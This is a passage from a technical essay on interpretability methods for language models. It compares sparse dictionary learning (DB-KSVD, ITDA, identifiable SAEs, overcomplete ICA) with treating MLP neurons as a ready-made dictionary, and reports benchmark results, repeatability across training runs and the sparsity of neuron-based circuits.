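| Variance explained | 0.817 | 0.794 |
| Sparse probing | 0.893 | 0.932 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.802 | 0.797 |

The weak interpretability scores on language may come from duplicate atoms. Many DB-KSVD atoms had a near-identical partner, with a cosine close to one, especially when few atoms were active. Such pairs may survive because of how matching pursuit selects atoms. After it uses one atom, the residual is perpendicular to that atom, so a near-duplicate could account for almost none of it, and the two are seldom active together. But they can split a feature's occurrences between them, and each update then fits both to the same direction. Each atom would be active on a rather arbitrary share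 of the occurrences, which would make it hard to describe.

To reduce the overlap, Valentin and colleagues borrowed the nested structure of Matryoshka SAEs. They split the atoms into groups of increasing size, fit the first group to the activations, fit the next to what the first left unexplained, and so on. Coherence fell, and the interpretability and absorption scores improved, while two other scores got slightly worse. This is consistent with the duplicates explanation but doesn't prove it, because nesting changes more than coherence.

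Low coherence also matters for knowing whether the coefficients are right. A slightly sharper form of the uniqueness guarantee given earlier requires

k < ½(1 + 1/M)

for coherence M. With 4,096 atoms in 2,304 dimensions, the Welch bound puts M at 0.014 or more, so even an ideal dictionary is guaranteed to work only up to 36 active atoms. Valentin and colleagues tested 20, 40 and 80. When M is close to one, as it is with near-duplicates, the guarantee covers at most a single active atom.

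They suggest that two such different methods may score alike because both are close to the theoretical limit. That is possible, but Chanin's audit found that dictionaries of quite different quality can get similar SAEBench scores, so equal scores need not mean that the dictionaries are equally good, let alone close to that limit. It is safer to conclude that replacing the SAE encoder with a greedy solver, and gradient descent with K-SVD, neither ruined the features nor clearly improved them.

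### Can inference be too strong?

DB-KSVD does not test whether a solver finds features the network can't read. Some of the benchmark scores involve changing activations and observing the model's response, but none isolates the disputed features, which are those a solver detects and an SAE misses.

A direct test would change the coefficients of just those features and see whether the model's output changes as expected. The change has to leave the reconstruction error alone, or the test will confuse the effect of the feature with the damage from an imperfect reconstruction. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, give the right form of the edit:

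x′ = x + A(s′ − s)

where s′ holds the altered coefficients. Everything the dictionary fails to explain stays in x.

Even a successful edit would not be conclusive. The survey describes a case in which researchers changed a model's answer by editing a direction with two parts, one that tracked the concept but had no effect on the output, and one that affected the output but was normally inactive. The edit passed the signal from the first part to the second, along a route that the model did not use by itself.

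BeFOND's high score for selective changes is some indirect evidence that iterative inference doesn't generally produce features with no effect on the model. But the test used only the features most relevant to each attribute, which an encoder might well have found too.

A weak encoder does little to prevent an SAE from finding structure that the network never learned to use. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite experiments in which SAEs trained on networks with random weights got similar aggregate scores, in several settings, to SAEs trained on real ones. A random network has learned nothing, so those features must reflect structure in the text or the architecture. If SAEs can find such structure, features from both SAEs and solvers need causal tests.

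The premise is also open to doubt. A single neuron in the next layer may be unable to isolate a feature, but later layers can combine many neurons, so the network as a whole can extract features far better than one projection and a threshold can. How much of this extra ability networks use is an open question.

### Atoms taken from stored activations

Inference-time decomposition of activations (ITDA), which Patrick Leask and colleagues introduced in 2025, is much simpler than K-SVD. It goes through a collection of activations and reconstructs each one by matching pursuit, using the atoms it has so far. If the reconstruction is poor, the activation itself becomes a new atom. ITDA doesn't use gradient descent or update old atoms.

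Leask and colleagues reported that training an ITDA dictionary takes about 1 per cent of the time and data needed for an SAE. ITDA reconstructed activations about as well as SAEs on some models, but somewhat worse in general. In Liu and Han's sparse probing tests, complete ICA was consistently more accurate than ITDA.

ITDA's likely weakness is that a stored activation mixes all the features present. If the first activation in the collection has our first two features at strength 1, the first atom points along (1, 1), which is not the direction of any feature. K-SVD and ICA combine many activations to cancel out the other features. On the other hand, one can trace each ITDA atom to the token and text it came from.

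### Do features repeat across training runs?

If a network has one set of feature directions, a good method should find the same ones each time. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* tested whether SAEs do this by training them several times on the same activations with different random seeds. For each pair of runs, it matched the atoms one to one by cosine similarity, then compared the dictionaries and the sets of active features.

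For a TopK SAE on Pythia-160M with 4,096 atoms and 40 active at a time, the cosine between matched atoms from different runs averaged 0.81, an angle of about 36°. The overlap between active sets (the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in either) averaged 0.40, so two runs typically agreed on about 23 of the 40 active features. This is a serious amount of disagreement for anyone trying to identify which features are present in a text.

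Part of the problem is that two runs can learn the same dictionary but assign different coefficients. Both could learn our three atoms perfectly, yet one could describe (1.2, 1.6) as (0, 0, 2) and the other as (1.2, 1.6, 0). The paper proves that for some dictionaries, given any continuous encoder, there is another that reconstructs equally well but activates different atoms on some inputs.

It also proves a positive result. Take two random activations and let S be the set of atoms active in at least one of them. The condition is that for every coefficient vector s that uses only atoms in S,

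(1 − δ)‖s‖² ≤ ‖As‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖s‖²

for some small δ. In words, different coefficients must give clearly different activations. Our three atoms fail if one activation uses the first two and another uses the third, because (0.6, 0.8, −1) then gives zero. The classical version of this condition covers every possible combination of atoms and is practically impossible to check, while this one covers only combinations that occur in the data. If it holds, and the active sets and coefficients are varied enough, then two SAEs with low reconstruction error must have nearly the same dictionary and coefficients, up to order and sign. As the error goes to zero, so do the differences.

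The paper's iSAE is a signed TopK SAE with a penalty that encourages this condition. The penalty sums the squared cosines between atoms, like the L2 cost of reconstruction ICA, but only for the 80 atoms that respond most strongly to an activation. Eighty atoms can all be perpendicular in 768 dimensions, so this penalty can push duplicates apart.

A second version replaces the one-step encoder with five steps of

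s ← AbsTopK(Cs + W_enc(x − b))

where C is a learned m × m matrix and AbsTopK is the signed form of TopK. This resembles ISTA, with C allowing active atoms to suppress others. The results on Pythia-160M were as follows, where the last column replaces each SAE's encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, a solver that refits all the coefficients after each pick:

| | Reconstruction error | Cosine of matched atoms | Overlap of active sets | Overlap with the solver |
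|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.350 |
| Signed TopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.398 |
| iSAE | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.472 |
| iSAE, five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.343 |

Allowing negative coefficients helped the most, raising the agreement from about 23 active features to 31. The new penalty made the solver's results more repeatable but the encoder's less repeatable, except on DINOv2, where it improved both.

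The last row, for the five-step encoder, matters most for overcomplete ICA. On synthetic activations with independent random atoms, this encoder solved the problem almost completely, with matched cosines of 0.999 and an overlap of 0.997. On the language model, it gave the best reconstruction but the least repeatable features. The paper attributes this to the optimisation, which may be getting stuck in different local optima. Alternatively, real activations may not have a unique sparse description, in which case several dictionaries would fit about equally well and a more flexible encoder would have more ways to choose among them. Under either explanation, better inference alone will probably not make an overcomplete dictionary reproducible.

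Repeatability is also only a minimum requirement. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a feature's recurrence across dictionaries doesn't show that its label is correct. Two runs may share a bias. Absorption, for example, lowers the penalty in every run.

### Neurons as a ready-made dictionary

All these methods learn directions from data, but the network's own weights already contain an overcomplete dictionary. In a transformer, each layer has an MLP block, whose neurons read from the residual stream and write back to it. As Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, put it, each neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector. The output of the block is therefore

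h_1v_1 + h_2v_2 + … 

with one term for every neuron, apart from a constant offset in some models. This has the same form as As, with the output vectors v_j as atoms (not scaled to length one) and the neuron activations h_j as coefficients.

Each layer usually has more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions. GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons per layer and 768 dimensions, while Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 and 4,096. Because the residual stream is a running sum, the final activation in Llama includes contributions from all 458,752 neurons in its 32 layers, or 112 per dimension, as well as from the attention layers and the embedding. We don't have to learn these atoms or infer their coefficients, because the network computes each coefficient h_j and we can record it. There is therefore no amortisation gap, no reconstruction error for the block, and no second training process whose results vary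 with the seed.

Researchers moved away from neurons because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues describe one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Superposition is the usual explanation, but they also argue that neurons would mix features without it. Suppose a neuron is either on or off, and that one of four equally likely features is present, each predicting a different next token. If the neuron turns on for the first feature only, the model predicts that token perfectly and otherwise splits its prediction evenly among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it turns on for the first two, the model always splits its prediction evenly between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training to predict the next token therefore favours the mixed neuron.

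### Small circuits made of neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) argues that earlier comparisons treated neurons unfairly. Many studies compared SAE features with the entries of the MLP block's output, which they treated as neurons. Those entries lie along the axes of the residual stream, which have no special meaning. The actual neurons come one step earlier, where the nonlinearity applies to each one separately, which encourages features to align with them.

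Their test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Given "The athlete that the managers like", for instance, the model should prefer "does" to "do". The aim is to find a circuit, a small set of units that accounts for this preference. The procedure scores each unit by its estimated effect on the preference, keeps the units with the highest scores, and replaces all the others with their average values. Two measures then show how good the circuit is:

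- Faithfulness is the share of the original preference that remains when only the circuit is left intact. It should be 1.
- Completeness is the share that remains when the circuit is replaced and everything else is left intact. It should be 0.

Using neurons instead of the block's outputs made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Neurons still did slightly worse than the features of public SAEs with eight times as many atoms as dimensions.

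Scoring units with RelP instead of the standard method, integrated gradients, closed the remaining gap. Integrated gradients averages the gradient at several points between two versions of the sentence. RelP makes the model linear around one sentence by holding the attention weights, normalisation factors and gates fixed, then multiplies the gradient by the change in the unit's activation. It needs one backward pass instead of ten. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

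This is good evidence that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features for this task. But the task is easy, with four sentence templates and 40 test pairs for each, and a small circuit isn't necessarily understandable. Arora and colleagues go further with a harder task, in which the model has to get from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. They found small sets of neurons for the separate steps, and changing these neurons changed the answer.

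### How many jobs does a neuron have?

Three pieces from the autumn of 2026 examine interpretability. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that treat the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. Roughly 90 per cent of these sides had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood. By contrast, the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' small model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability in 2023.

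Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks most of the apparent mixing comes from neurons that gradually come to detect things associated with what they already detect. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result would call it a mixture. According to the essay, the 90 per cent figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and what one treats as a single thing.

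In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of many small MLP blocks. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the chosen experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents then wrote descriptions of individual neurons. A second model used these to predict whether a neuron would respond to a passage, and was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text, which is an easy contrast. In a harder test, replacing a removed neuron's activations with ones simulated from its description repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage, though only where the neuron was strongly active. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

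Anthropic's contribution looks at what neurons write instead of what activates them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, interpret each neuron's output vector, and check their readings by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. They answer three objections to neurons:

- Neurons respond to unrelated inputs. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.
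- Representations change from layer to layer. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.
- Facts are spread over many neurons. This is true, and it usually took changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but the neurons involved generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

One example is a neuron in Llama that adds the name "John" both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John. In dictionary terms, the atom has a clear meaning, but its coefficient responds to unrelated contexts. The atom's meaning is enough to explain what the neuron does to the output, but it is less helpful for monitoring, where a strong coefficient should reveal what the text is about.

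Their safety tests in Part 2 show the same limit. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

### How many neurons does one token need?

The case for using plain neurons is weakest on sparsity. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated Goodfire's pruning test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The published figure for Goodfire's own model, 7.8 per cent of active neurons, also leaves out an expert that processes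 every token. Including that expert raises the figure to about 18 per cent, or 12 per cent if all the neurons are ranked together.

These numbers are consistent with Arora and colleagues' 200 neurons, because a circuit for one grammatical choice can be small even when predicting ordinary text well takes many more neurons. But the numbers also show that neurons are less sparse than the codes ICA assumes. The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers and 5,376 dimensions, so 286,000 neurons come to about 4,600 per layer, nearly one per dimension. An SAE typically uses between a few dozen and a few hundred features.

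By the rough count given earlier, sparse recovery of 4,600 active coefficients out of 21,504 would need about 7,100 dimensions. A solver given only the MLP block's output would therefore probably fail to recover the neuron activations, even with the true output vectors as its dictionary. We can read the activations only because the network computes them explicitly. Overcomplete ICA would also be unlikely to return the neurons as its atoms if a much sparser description exists, because that description would have a higher probability under its prior.

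*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that explanations of neurons are most valuable when a model behaves unexpectedly, and calls for testing them on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. SAEs and ICA need the same tests, because they learn their directions from ordinary text and could miss features that appear only in unusual situations. Neurons don't have to be learned from a separate sample of text, though their descriptions still depend on one.

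Neurons and learned dictionaries may suit different parts of a network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where compression is much more necessary, but not among the neurons, because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If so, neurons are the natural units for following what an MLP block computes. They are less convenient for reading the residual stream, where many neurons and attention layers may contribute to the same feature. An overcomplete dictionary could combine those contributions into one coefficient. Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on neurons, where Linsefors expects the least superposition, while Liu and Han and most later researchers have worked on the residual stream.
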